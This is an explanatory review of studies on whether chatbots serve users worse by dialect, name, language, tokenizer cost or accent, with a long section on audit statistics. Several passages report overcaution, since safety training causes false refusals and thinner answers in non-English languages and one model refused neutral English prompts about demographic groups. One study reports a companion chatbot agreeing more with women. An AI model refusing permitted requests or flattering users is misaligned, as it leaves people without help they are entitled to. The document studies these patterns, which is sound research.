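All 34 models were checked for copying errors in spelling or grammar from a request, and they seldom did. However, when a request was poorly organised or used a narrow vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness, though the evidence for this comes from only three models. A learner who asks in broken English for help with an email will therefore probably get one with correct spelling but rather plain language. Chatbots probably match simple words because they adapt to a user's style, and avoid copying misspellings because most of the text they learned from contains few.

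Overall quality followed a different pattern, with content and mechanics having larger effects than vocabulary and grammar. Zhou and colleagues suggest that content and mechanics affect how clear a request is, while richer words and better grammar add little once the meaning is clear. This is plausible, since a model may process a misspelled word correctly but misinterpret a request because of a missing full stop or a run-together list. Mechanics includes spelling, but the test doesn't separate the two, so it can't show how much spelling matters by itself.

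Zhou and colleagues left organisation out of the main formula because its scores rose and fell so closely with the others that they couldn't reliably separate its effect. They included it in a second analysis, which compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, and found that its effect on quality was close to zero. In the same analysis, better grammar went with worse answers. This more likely reflects the difficulty of separating five closely related scores than any real harm from good grammar. The general finding that clearer requests get better answers seems much more reliable than any ranking of the features.

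The size of the effect depends partly on the task. Grammar and mechanics made little difference for translation requests. Results for fiction differed slightly from those for the other tasks, in that richer vocabulary in the request was associated with lower-quality answers.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. The judge's quality scores agreed only moderately with people's. A second model rated the fluency of the requests, and when Zhou and colleagues tested it on 656 essays by learners of English, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the learners' known levels. Random errors in the fluency ratings would usually make an effect look smaller than it is. But if the judge's scores were biased toward polished prose, they could exaggerate the effect by underrating plain answers that would have served the user well.

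### The same request under another name

The 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues tested models that are now old, but it remains useful because it used many real requests to ChatGPT. It covered six OpenAI models and 1.1 million distinct requests from paying users. For a narrower comparison of answer quality, the researchers took 100,000 random requests in English, had GPT-4o-mini answer each one with different names given for the user, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

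To compare men and women, they used 30 common names, including Jennifer and Michael. To compare racial groups, they used 320 names common among Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1 percent between the sexes and by at most 0.15 percent between races, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On a five-point scale, 0.15 percent is less than 0.01 of a point, while the smallest effect in FABLE, for one level of one feature, was 0.04. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and criteria, but the effect of a name was clearly tiny.

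With 100,000 requests, a general drop in quality for one group would almost certainly have shown up. An average over random requests could still hide a problem in a rare task. If women's names lowered the quality of answers by 0.2 points on one request in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, the overall gap would be 0.002 points. Similarly, every model in the study produced harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs of answers across random chats, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in more than 2 percent when asked to write a story.

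The answers also differed slightly in style. When GPT-4o had to choose which of two answers used simpler language, it chose the one for a woman's name 52.1 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When it had to choose which gave more context, it chose the one for a man's name 51.4 percent of the time. On requests for career advice, men more often got the more detailed answer. These gaps are small, and GPT-4o's judgments of simplicity agreed only loosely with people's, so users might not notice them. But a chatbot that regularly gave women less detail could be serving them worse even if each answer scored well on its own.

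OpenAI's training and instructions probably contributed to the result. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers to "What is 44:4" before and after the training stage in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. Before that stage, a user named Melissa got an answer about a ratio of adults to infants, and one named Anthony got an answer about chromosomes. Afterward, both got the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One example proves little, since the model's responses vary anyway, but in the tasks they compared, the finished models' scores for harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times lower than before that stage.

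ChatGPT could receive a user's name in two ways. When users wrote a profile of themselves, the product told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests and that it shouldn't mention the information unless it was directly related. ChatGPT could also store the name in its memory of earlier chats, without this warning, and harmful stereotypes were then about twice as common, though still rare. A null result under such instructions is good news for ChatGPT's users, but it doesn't show that another company's chatbot would behave equally well if it stored the same name without the warning.

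### What changing a name leaves out

A name test uses the same messages for every group, so it doesn't measure gaps caused by differences in how groups write or what they ask about. If a message in African American English gets a bad answer whether the stored name is Lakisha or Emily, the measured gap is zero. Similarly, if one group asks more often about immigration law and the chatbot is poor at immigration law, replaying those questions under other names would produce equally poor answers for everyone.

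A little algebra shows how this fits with the other two studies. Let Q(n, w, t) be the average quality of answers for people with names n, wording w and tasks t. The full difference in service between groups A and B has three parts:

Q(B, B, B) − Q(A, A, A) = [Q(B, B, B) − Q(A, B, B)] + [Q(A, B, B) − Q(A, A, B)] + [Q(A, A, B) − Q(A, A, A)].

The first bracket changes only the name, the second only the wording, and the third only the tasks. OpenAI's study estimated the first effect and found it close to zero. The Rufus audit and FABLE estimated effects like the second and found some of them substantial. Neither kind of test covers the third, because matched prompts keep the task the same. So a company could correctly report that names make no difference while many of its users get worse answers.

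The studies also differ in other ways:

| | Harvey and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Dialect grammar and typing errors | Fluency of the request | Stored first name |
| Task | Shopping questions published by Amazon | Real writing requests, translated from Chinese | Random real requests to ChatGPT |
| System | Rufus, including its product search | 34 open-weight models | GPT-4o-mini |
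| Measure | Share of answers that were unsure or incorrect, marked by hand | Overall score from a model judge | Scores for several qualities from a model judge |
| Result | More incorrect answers in three of five dialects | 0.04 to 0.14 points per level of fluency | No significant difference |

Any of these differences could have contributed to the disagreement. For example, a wrong answer about a jacket counts as a complete failure in the Rufus audit, but a judge that also scores politeness and clarity might deduct only a point or two. Rufus may also fail more easily than a general chatbot because it has to classify each message as a question or a search before responding.

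The experiment by Tonneau and colleagues is the best evidence that the signal matters by itself, because they put the same questions to the same models and changed only how the user's race came across. They stored names much as ChatGPT does. With names, Black and white users got almost the same pattern of answers (a correlation of about 0.99), and average outcomes were close to equal. Dialect and plain statements of race often produced a gap. Overall, the way the model learned about the user made more difference than the user's race did. Averaged over all the signals, answers for Black and white users under the same signal had a correlation of 0.98, while answers for users of the same race under different signals had a correlation of 0.66.

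That matches the contrast between OpenAI's result and the Rufus audit, although Tonneau and colleagues measured differences in advice, not in quality. Weeber and colleagues measured quality more directly in one task, which had models judge whether 500 medical claims were true or false. They found that models could be more than five percentage points less accurate for non-binary users than for men, depending on how the prompt indicated gender. A name test would have trouble finding this gap because no first name reliably indicates that someone is non-binary. OpenAI tested a profile that said "I'm non-binary" and found no significant bias, but it was looking for stereotypes rather than wrong answers.

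### Evidence from people's own words

These experiments don't show how much the gaps matter for people writing naturally. In a study described by Harvey and colleagues, Eve Fleisig and co-authors gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text written by speakers of ten varieties of English. Native speakers evaluated the responses and found more stereotyping and condescension in those to the less prestigious varieties. Using text people had already written avoids the problem of exaggerated grammar, but the speakers wrote it for other purposes, and the findings mostly concern the tone of the responses rather than whether they helped.

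*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models to test whether signs of a user's identity affected later answers about medical care, legal rights, government benefits and other subjects. The answers changed even where identity should have made no difference, including on medical questions that a doctor had checked to make sure the right advice didn't depend on the user's demographic group. These signs of identity are realistic, but a model may have reacted to the subject of the earlier conversation rather than to how the person wrote.

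The same difficulty affects comparisons of how chatbots respond to their users in practice. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined AI companions, chatbots that people use for company and emotional support. GPT-4.1 agreed with beliefs expressed by women 19 percentage points more often than with beliefs expressed by men. The samples were small and the comparison was exploratory. The women may also have expressed beliefs that were easier to agree with. Even if the gap is real, it isn't obvious who got the worse service, because someone who says that all their friends secretly hate them may be better off with a chatbot that disagrees.

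## Gaps between languages and between voices

A chatbot can give a worse answer to a question in Filipino or Amharic than to the same question in English. Models learn from much less text in most other languages than in English, split that text into more tokens, and get most of their safety training in English.

### Less text to learn from

English makes up about 45 percent of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers train on, according to figures cited in *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025). The rest is in thousands of other languages. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if little text in it is available for training.

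Later training doesn't easily make up for the shortage. *The Language Barrier* (2024) translated a set of human judgements about helpful and harmful answers into several languages and trained a model on them. The model then followed instructions better and gave fewer harmful answers in high-resource languages, but improved little or not at all in low-resource ones. A model seems to need a fair command of a language before further training in it helps much.

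In *The Token Tax* (2025), Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English. The gap was 15 points for an early version of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering, and about 35 for Llama 3.1 405B. All these models are old by late 2026, but the spread between them suggests that better models can narrow the gap.

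### More tokens for the same sentence

A model processes text as tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list that the developers make before training. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a language that hardly appears in the text used to make the list may be split into many.

The number of tokens matters because developers who build on a commercial model usually pay per token, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is also limited in tokens. If a language needs twice as many tokens as English, the same answer costs twice as much and takes about twice as long, and the context window holds only half as much of a conversation. The higher price is mostly an allocation harm, but the slower answers and shorter memory are quality-of-service harms.

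Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in 124 translations of the same English news articles. The premium for a language is the number of tokens in the translation divided by the number in the English original. These are some of the results for four tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens:

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-5 family) | DeepSeek V3 | Google Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
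|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, needs 14 times as many tokens as English with Mistral's tokenizer but less than three times as many with Google's, so the gap depends heavily on choices that developers make. Even French, which has plenty of text online, needs more tokens than English. Across the tokenizers Serval tested, a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much French as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English. Serval's company has a competing tokenizer for French, but anyone can easily repeat most of these counts.

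*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a premium of 7.36 for Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, with OpenAI's tokenizer. At that rate, Amharic speakers would fit only 13.6 percent as much text as English speakers into the same number of tokens. The 7.36 figure is probably too high, because Somide compared tokens per word, and Amharic often uses one word where English uses several. If an Amharic translation had 30 percent fewer words than the English original, for example, the premium would be 7.36 × 0.7, or about 5.2.

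The same method can also make a premium look too small. Somide's figure for Yoruba is 1.85, but *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports 2.37 for tutoring material with the same GPT-4o tokenizer. Some of the difference may come from the texts. Both figures show a large penalty for a language that uses the Latin alphabet.

It is less clear whether extra tokens make answers less accurate. Lundin and colleagues compared accuracy with tokens per word for ten models in five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons, but only 12 remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Languages that need many tokens also tend to have little training text, and the study couldn't separate the effects of the two.

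Developers can partly repair a tokenizer after training. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added new tokens for characters that a model had split into several tokens. In tests on 12 languages with a small Llama model, the shorter token sequence often produced nearly the same internal state as the original. This is promising, but it doesn't yet show that users would get equally good answers.

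### Safety training in English

Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse, and the examples are mostly in English, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, point out. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested whether this training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They took four open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and compared each with an edited copy that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and in machine translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The safety cost for a language L is the share of comparisons that the edited copy won:

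Cost_L = P(edited copy preferred | L).

Most of the other languages showed a larger loss than English. Because the two versions are about equally proficient in each language, this points to the safety training rather than to a poor grasp of the language. On the most borderline set of questions, the loss came mainly from false refusals. On the other two sets, the original models refused barely more often than the copies, but their answers tended to be less thorough and harder to act on, which a count of refusals would not have shown.

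Safety training made Qwen3 only slightly less helpful in some languages, but apparently only because the training had little effect in them. Users of those languages got fuller answers and less protection. Yoon and colleagues chose questions that were likely to trigger a refusal, so the effect on everyday requests is probably smaller.

English speakers can also be the ones wrongly refused. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on neutral English and Swahili prompts about demographic groups. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, while Gemini refused none in either language. Most of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The paper suggests that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words rather than to the prompts' meaning, which would fit with safety training that mostly uses English examples. *PowerBench* (2026), a test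 of how models handle requests that would shift power, also found that different models favour different languages.

### Filipino questions and twelve languages

KatotohananQA is a Filipino version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Poole-Dayan and her co-authors used. It has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer to choose from. Nery and colleagues gave both versions to seven models that people could use for free in 2025. The models averaged 94.72 percent in English and 83.87 percent in Filipino. Of the 5,530 pairs of answers, 670 were right only in English and 70 only in Filipino.

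| Model | Gap in points | English | Filipino |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 97.72% | 97.72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.01 | 94.68% | 93.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.79 | 97.85% | 95.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.59 | 97.34% | 89.75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10.89 | 96.08% | 85.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.20 | 94.68% | 68.48% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.46 | 84.68% | 57.22% |

Only DeepSeek R1 has a gap close to the average of almost 11 points. Two models account for about 70 percent of that average, and the other five have an average gap of 4.5 points. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent, so DeepSeek V3 did only slightly better than chance in Filipino.

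Some of the lowest scores may result from how the program scored responses. It took the first letter of each response as the model's choice, so a reply that began "Ang sagot", Filipino for "the answer", would have counted as A. Models were told to reply with only the letter, but one that followed instructions less well in Filipino could have lost points even when it chose the correct answer.

If a model can do equally well in both languages, it is tempting to think of English as the ceiling that other languages are approaching. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, found otherwise. They took an existing English test of 40 short puzzles and added versions in 11 other languages. In one puzzle, John deceives Mary, Lucy is deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaking linguists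 adapted the puzzles from English, and 40 native speakers of each language took the test along with three models. These are the estimated shares of correct answers for seven of the languages:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Turkish | 96% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
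| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

English ranked sixth of the twelve languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, it was in a statistical tie for first with Spanish, Italian, Russian and Dutch. These results show that a model's best language isn't always English, but forty puzzles with similar grammar aren't enough to rank languages in general, and these models are no longer the leading ones.

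Nobody has a good explanation for the strong results in Spanish and Italian. The amount of training text can't fully explain them, since English has the most. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may suit some languages better than others, but Serval's token counts don't support this if suiting a language means using few tokens. DeepSeek's tokenizer uses 48 percent more tokens for Italian than for English and 5 percent fewer for Chinese, yet DeepSeek-V3 got 93 percent of the puzzles right in Italian and 73 percent in Chinese.

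### Election questions in Spanish

Questions about voting are closer to what people ask chatbots than the puzzles and the quiz are, and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put the same questions to six models in English and Spanish for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They asked 15 practical questions for each of ten American states, such as whether a voter there can use a mail ballot. Analysts compared the answers with official information.

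The models gave accurate and complete answers 71 percent of the time in English and 55 percent in Spanish. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12 percent of the total in English and 18 percent in Spanish. Nearly two thirds of the gap came from accurate answers that left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. On the question about voting by mail, the share of complete answers was 35 points lower in Spanish.

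Every model did worse in Spanish, though by very different amounts. GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 82 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 64 to 40, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61 to 38. The analysts asked each question once, so the smaller drops could be partly due to chance. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, and the companies' own apps may behave differently.

The models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages, so the shortage of Spanish sources that ISD has suggested as a cause can explain at most part of the gap. Another part may come from answers written without a web search. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. Some Spanish answers also translated terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

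The gap nearly vanished when the questions contained false or misleading claims about elections. The models refuted these claims 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. A company that tested its chatbot only on well-known false claims would have concluded that its Spanish service was fine. Journalists have debunked many such claims at length, while few people write about the rules for correcting a signature on an Arizona ballot.

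### What equal service would mean

Both voters in the election study live under the same law, so the right answer is the same in both languages. Most comparisons between languages lack this advantage. Translating a general test may make it harder, or the test may cover things that speakers of the other language don't care about.

KatotohananQA has both problems. Nery and colleagues deliberately kept the original's Western content, so some questions concern American law and police procedures, and one asks in Filipino about the benefits of "eating an apple a day", with the proverb left in English. But GPT-5 did equally well in both languages, which suggests that most of the translated questions were still answerable. Translation alone probably doesn't explain why other models lost more than 25 points.

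Giving people the same test is a better check on difficulty. In the twelve-language study, GPT-4o scored 12 points below people in English and 39 points below them in Japanese. The gap was therefore 27 points wider in Japanese, while the model's own score was only 23 points lower, so the Japanese puzzles were, if anything, easier for people.

Equal scores on translated questions don't guarantee equal service. A chatbot could score as well in Filipino as in English and still know little about Philippine tax forms or local schools. Researchers could instead collect questions that speakers of each language actually ask, but then each language has a different test, and a lower score may only mean that its questions were harder. It makes sense to use both kinds of test, and to have native speakers judge whether the answers to local questions would have helped.

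Differences in style raise a similar problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on an Anthropic analysis in which Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and more rigorous in English and Russian, questioning assumptions and correcting details more. If the warmth comes at the expense of corrections, a Hindi speaker with a mistaken belief about a medicine is worse served than an English speaker with the same belief, even though the Hindi speaker may well prefer the warmer reply.

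Reducing the gap for one language can also make a system work less well for users of another. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of English and French. Raising the share of French from zero to 25 percent cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to 75 percent reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3 percent, while English text needed 3.8 percent more. In this experiment, at least, most of the gap could be closed with little harm to English users, and only closing the last part required a trade-off between the two groups.

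### Accents and other voices

When a user speaks instead of typing, the software can also mishear the question. Koenecke and colleagues found a racial gap in transcription errors in 2020, and it is hard to say how much of it remains. Two of the three models in the accent experiment by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues transcribed every accent about equally well, which is encouraging. But the experiment's cloned voices reading prepared questions are probably easier to transcribe than the interviews in the 2020 study. Running current products on the 2020 recordings would be a more direct test, provided that developers haven't trained on them.

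Results for accents don't carry over to age or speech impairment, which are also harder to test. An artificial voice can read one question in several accents, but it may poorly imitate a stammer or slurred speech after a stroke. Researchers therefore need recordings of real speakers. People with impairments also differ widely, so an average error rate could look tolerable while the product was useless to some of them. Reporting how many speakers the product fails for most of the time would be more informative.

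Gaps between voices can add to gaps between languages. Suppose a voice assistant correctly recognises 95 percent of questions in English and 90 percent in Spanish, then answers election questions as well as the models in the ISD study did. If a misheard question never gets a complete answer, English speakers would get one about 67 percent of the time and Spanish speakers about 50 percent. The gap would be about 18 points, but a test with typed questions would show a gap of only 16.

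## Telling a real gap from chance

A chatbot that treats two groups identically will usually still refuse slightly more requests from one of them, because the count depends partly on which requests happen to be in the sample. Researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a gap is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5 percent. Tests of language models often skip this step. Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers tend to print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

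### How many prompts a small gap needs

Suppose a chatbot's true refusal rate is 3 percent for group A and 5 percent for group B. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap (a "power" of 80 percent) with a test at the 5 percent level. The number of independent prompts needed per group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²,

where p_A and p_B are the two rates, and z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 are the values for the chosen level and power. With these rates,

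n = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500.

The formula for the number of prompts needed divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps take many prompts to detect. Telling 3 percent from 4 percent would take about 5,300 prompts per group.

With 200 prompts per group, the auditor would detect the 2-point gap between 3 and 5 percent about 17 percent of the time. A gap in a sample that small has to be nearly 4 points to be significant, so when the auditor did detect one, the reported gap would be about twice as large as the real one. There is therefore good reason to expect the first reports of a gap to shrink when someone repeats the study.

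A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. ChatGPT refused none of the 50 counselling questions in the study of LGBTQIA+ users, but a chatbot with a true refusal rate of 5.8 percent would still have about a one in twenty chance of answering all 50.

### Many tests and many groups

Audits usually compare several groups on several tasks, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent significance level and there are no real differences, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

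The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of the 20 results needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This prevents most false alarms but also misses many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Harvey and colleagues used in the Rufus audit, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that researchers call significant. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

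p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05.

The k smallest p-values then count as significant. Suppose five of the 20 p-values are below 0.05: 0.001, 0.006, 0.007, 0.03 and 0.04. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. The third is the last p-value within its limit, so the first three count as significant, even though the second is slightly above its own limit. Under the Bonferroni correction, only the first would have counted.

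*VIBE* applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to 120 tests, covering 12 speech models, five tasks, and differences by gender and accent. Without a correction, about six of the tests would have been significant by chance alone. After the correction, 53 of the 60 gender tests and 19 of the 60 accent tests were significant, so chance can't explain most of these differences. The differences are in the content of answers, such as which hobbies a model suggests, and not necessarily in quality. The correction works only if researchers count every test they ran, including those they left out of the paper.

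A similar problem arises when someone compares many groups and reports the gap between the best and the worst. Suppose a chatbot fails 10 percent of the time for each of ten groups, and an auditor sends 200 prompts per group. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. With ten groups, the highest and lowest measured rates differ on average by 3.08 standard errors, or about 6.5 points. With two groups, the average difference would be 2.4 points.

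In an ordinary test between two groups of this size, a gap of 5.9 points counts as significant. An auditor who ran that test on the best and worst of the ten groups would find a "significant" gap more than half the time. A test designed for ten groups would require about 9.5 points. Worst-group performance has the same flaw. The highest of the ten failure rates would be about 13 percent on average, and a company that tested more groups would tend to look worse.

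Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the best-minus-worst gap that Fairlearn reports. All of them overstated the true differences, most of all when the groups were small. For one summary, the variance of the groups' rates, there is a simple correction, which is to subtract the part that sampling error would produce:

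V = Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) − Σ SEₖ² / K,

where Yₖ is the measured rate for group k, Ȳ is the average rate, K is the number of groups and SEₖ is the standard error for group k. In the example with ten groups, sampling error contributes 4.5 squared points. If the observed variance were also 4.5, nothing would remain. If it were 13.5, the remaining 9 would mean that the true rates typically differ from their average by about 3 points.

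Bootstrapping, the usual way to calculate error margins for these summaries, redraws samples from the data many times and recalculates the summary each time, but the redrawing also adds noise. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 groups that all got equally good service. The usual 95 percent margin around the uncorrected variance never included the true value of zero. With a second correction, for the noise from redrawing, the margin included zero more than 99 percent of the time. On real census data, a model that predicts people's incomes seemed to identify high earners better in some racial and age groups than in others. After the correction, the differences were no longer distinguishable from zero.

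An auditor can instead test the group with the worst result again on new prompts. If that result was due to chance, the group's rate will probably move back toward the average.

### Four versions of the same question

The sample-size formula assumes that every prompt is independent evidence, but audits often make many prompts from a few questions. The Rufus audit's 120 prompts per dialect were 30 questions at four levels of formality. If a chatbot fails a question about washing a jacket, it will probably also fail the same question without capital letters. For m versions of each question, the effective number of independent prompts is

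n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the 120 prompts are worth 120 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 48 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth only 30.

The correlation has to come from data because it varies widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated it at about 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template and about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95 percent error margin contained the true score only about half the time.

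Clips from the same speaker form a cluster in the same way. *VIBE*'s gender test uses 7,442 clips recorded by only 91 actors. To estimate how large a difference chance would produce, the researchers randomly reassigned the gender labels 10,000 times, always giving all of an actor's clips the same label. Shuffling the labels of individual clips would have made the results look much more certain than they were.

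Matched prompts recover some of the lost precision, because the auditor can compare the groups on each question. Suppose a chatbot gets the same 300 questions from two groups, and fails 30 of them for group A and 45 for group B. If the auditor treats these as separate samples, the gap is 5 points with an error margin of 5.3 points, so it could be chance. But suppose 25 of the questions fail for both groups. Then 5 fail only for A and 20 only for B, and the error margin falls to 3.2 points. The general formula is

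SE_gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two groups' results on the same questions, about 0.64 in this case. Without the pairing, the auditor would have needed about 800 questions for the same precision.

With four versions of each question, the auditor can average the gap over the versions and then analyse the 30 averages. Pairing keeps questions that are hard for everyone from adding noise, but the gap itself may still vary between questions. In the Rufus audit, it depended heavily on whether a question had a verb that could be dropped. The 120 versions therefore can't be treated as 120 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it calculates error margins.

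### Different answers to the same prompt

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at different randomness settings. Between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got different outcomes on different tries, such as a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. Even with the randomness turned off, 5 to 12 percent did, partly because the model judging the responses labelled similar ones differently. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Larsen's figures don't apply directly to harmless questions or to the leading chatbots, but borderline requests seem the most likely to vary, and studies of unequal refusal often use them.

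The variation also changes how much a refusal affects the user. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models to edit pictures of faces, repeating each request five times. OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request, while Google's was more consistent. Suppose a model always refuses the same 10 percent of one group's questions, but has a 10 percent chance of refusing any question from another group. A single run would show about the same refusal rate for both, but the second group can usually get an answer by asking again.

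Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise, but the variance between questions remains. The variance of the average score is (V_q + V_r / K) / n, where V_q is the variance between questions, V_r is the variance between runs of the same question, K is the number of runs per question and n is the number of questions. In an example of Miller's, two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few runs, the money is better spent on new questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than a simple comparison can.

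An easy safeguard is to send group A's prompts twice and compare the two runs as if they came from different groups. If the two runs differ from each other about as much as they differ from group B's, the auditor hasn't found a gap between the groups. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a test of this kind, with two samples from one model. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, was written partly because one model's results can differ from each other by more than the reported gap between two models.

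Repeating a prompt doesn't show how much depends on its wording, though. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, refusal rates sometimes differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same group. Suppose refusal rates typically vary by 3 points between biographies of the same group. If each group has only one biography, the measured gap between two groups will typically be off by 4.2 points, however many questions the researcher asks. With ten biographies per group, this error falls to 1.3 points. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) used a similar design, with ten names per group and ten responses to each.

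Messing (2026) makes the same argument about the choice of model judge and the wording of its instructions in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In two of Messing's applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70 percent too small. On a set of safety questions, the choice among three judges accounted for 44 percent of the uncertainty, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 1 percent. A small trial that varies every factor a little can show where more data would help.

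### From 15 to 33 percent

*From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, the April 2026 study of spoken assistants, combines most of these difficulties. It used the same 40 questions and three speech models as the accent experiment by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, with 12 artificial voices, one for each combination of accent and gender. A program scored how closely each response matched its question in meaning, and the study counted the lowest quarter of each model's scores as low quality. The study found no significant difference between the combinations, although the share of low-quality responses ranged from 15 to 33 percent, or from about 6 to 13 of the 40 questions.

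Chance could easily produce a gap this large. If every voice had a true rate of 25 percent and the responses were independent, the standard error for each voice would be 6.8 points, and the expected gap between the best and worst of 12 voices would be about 22 points. The observed gap was 18. But the responses were probably not independent, since the voices all asked the same questions and some questions may get poor answers in any voice. With a correlation of 0.5 between voices on the same question, the expected gap would be about 16 points, slightly less than the observed gap.

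The result doesn't show that the service was equal, either. If the true rates for two of the voices were 20 and 30 percent, a simple comparison on 40 questions would detect the difference only about 18 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 290 questions per voice. A test that used the matching between questions would do better, and so would one that used the full scores, because sorting them into "low quality" and everything else discards information. But separating the effect of an accent from the effect of one particular voice requires more speakers, not just more questions.

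The mixed results of Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, much the same team, need similar caution. In the head-to-head comparisons, answers to Eastern European voices lost more often than they won, with a p-value of 0.007. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the 334 wins and losses are independent. They come from only about 90 answers to Eastern European voices, each of which the judge compared with answers to the five other accents. Eastern European was also the worst of six accents, and a Bonferroni correction for that alone would raise the p-value to about 0.04. The human raters also ranked these answers low, which makes it more likely that the answers really were less helpful. The two experiments justify a larger test with many speakers per accent, but they don't establish that speech models serve Eastern European speakers worse.

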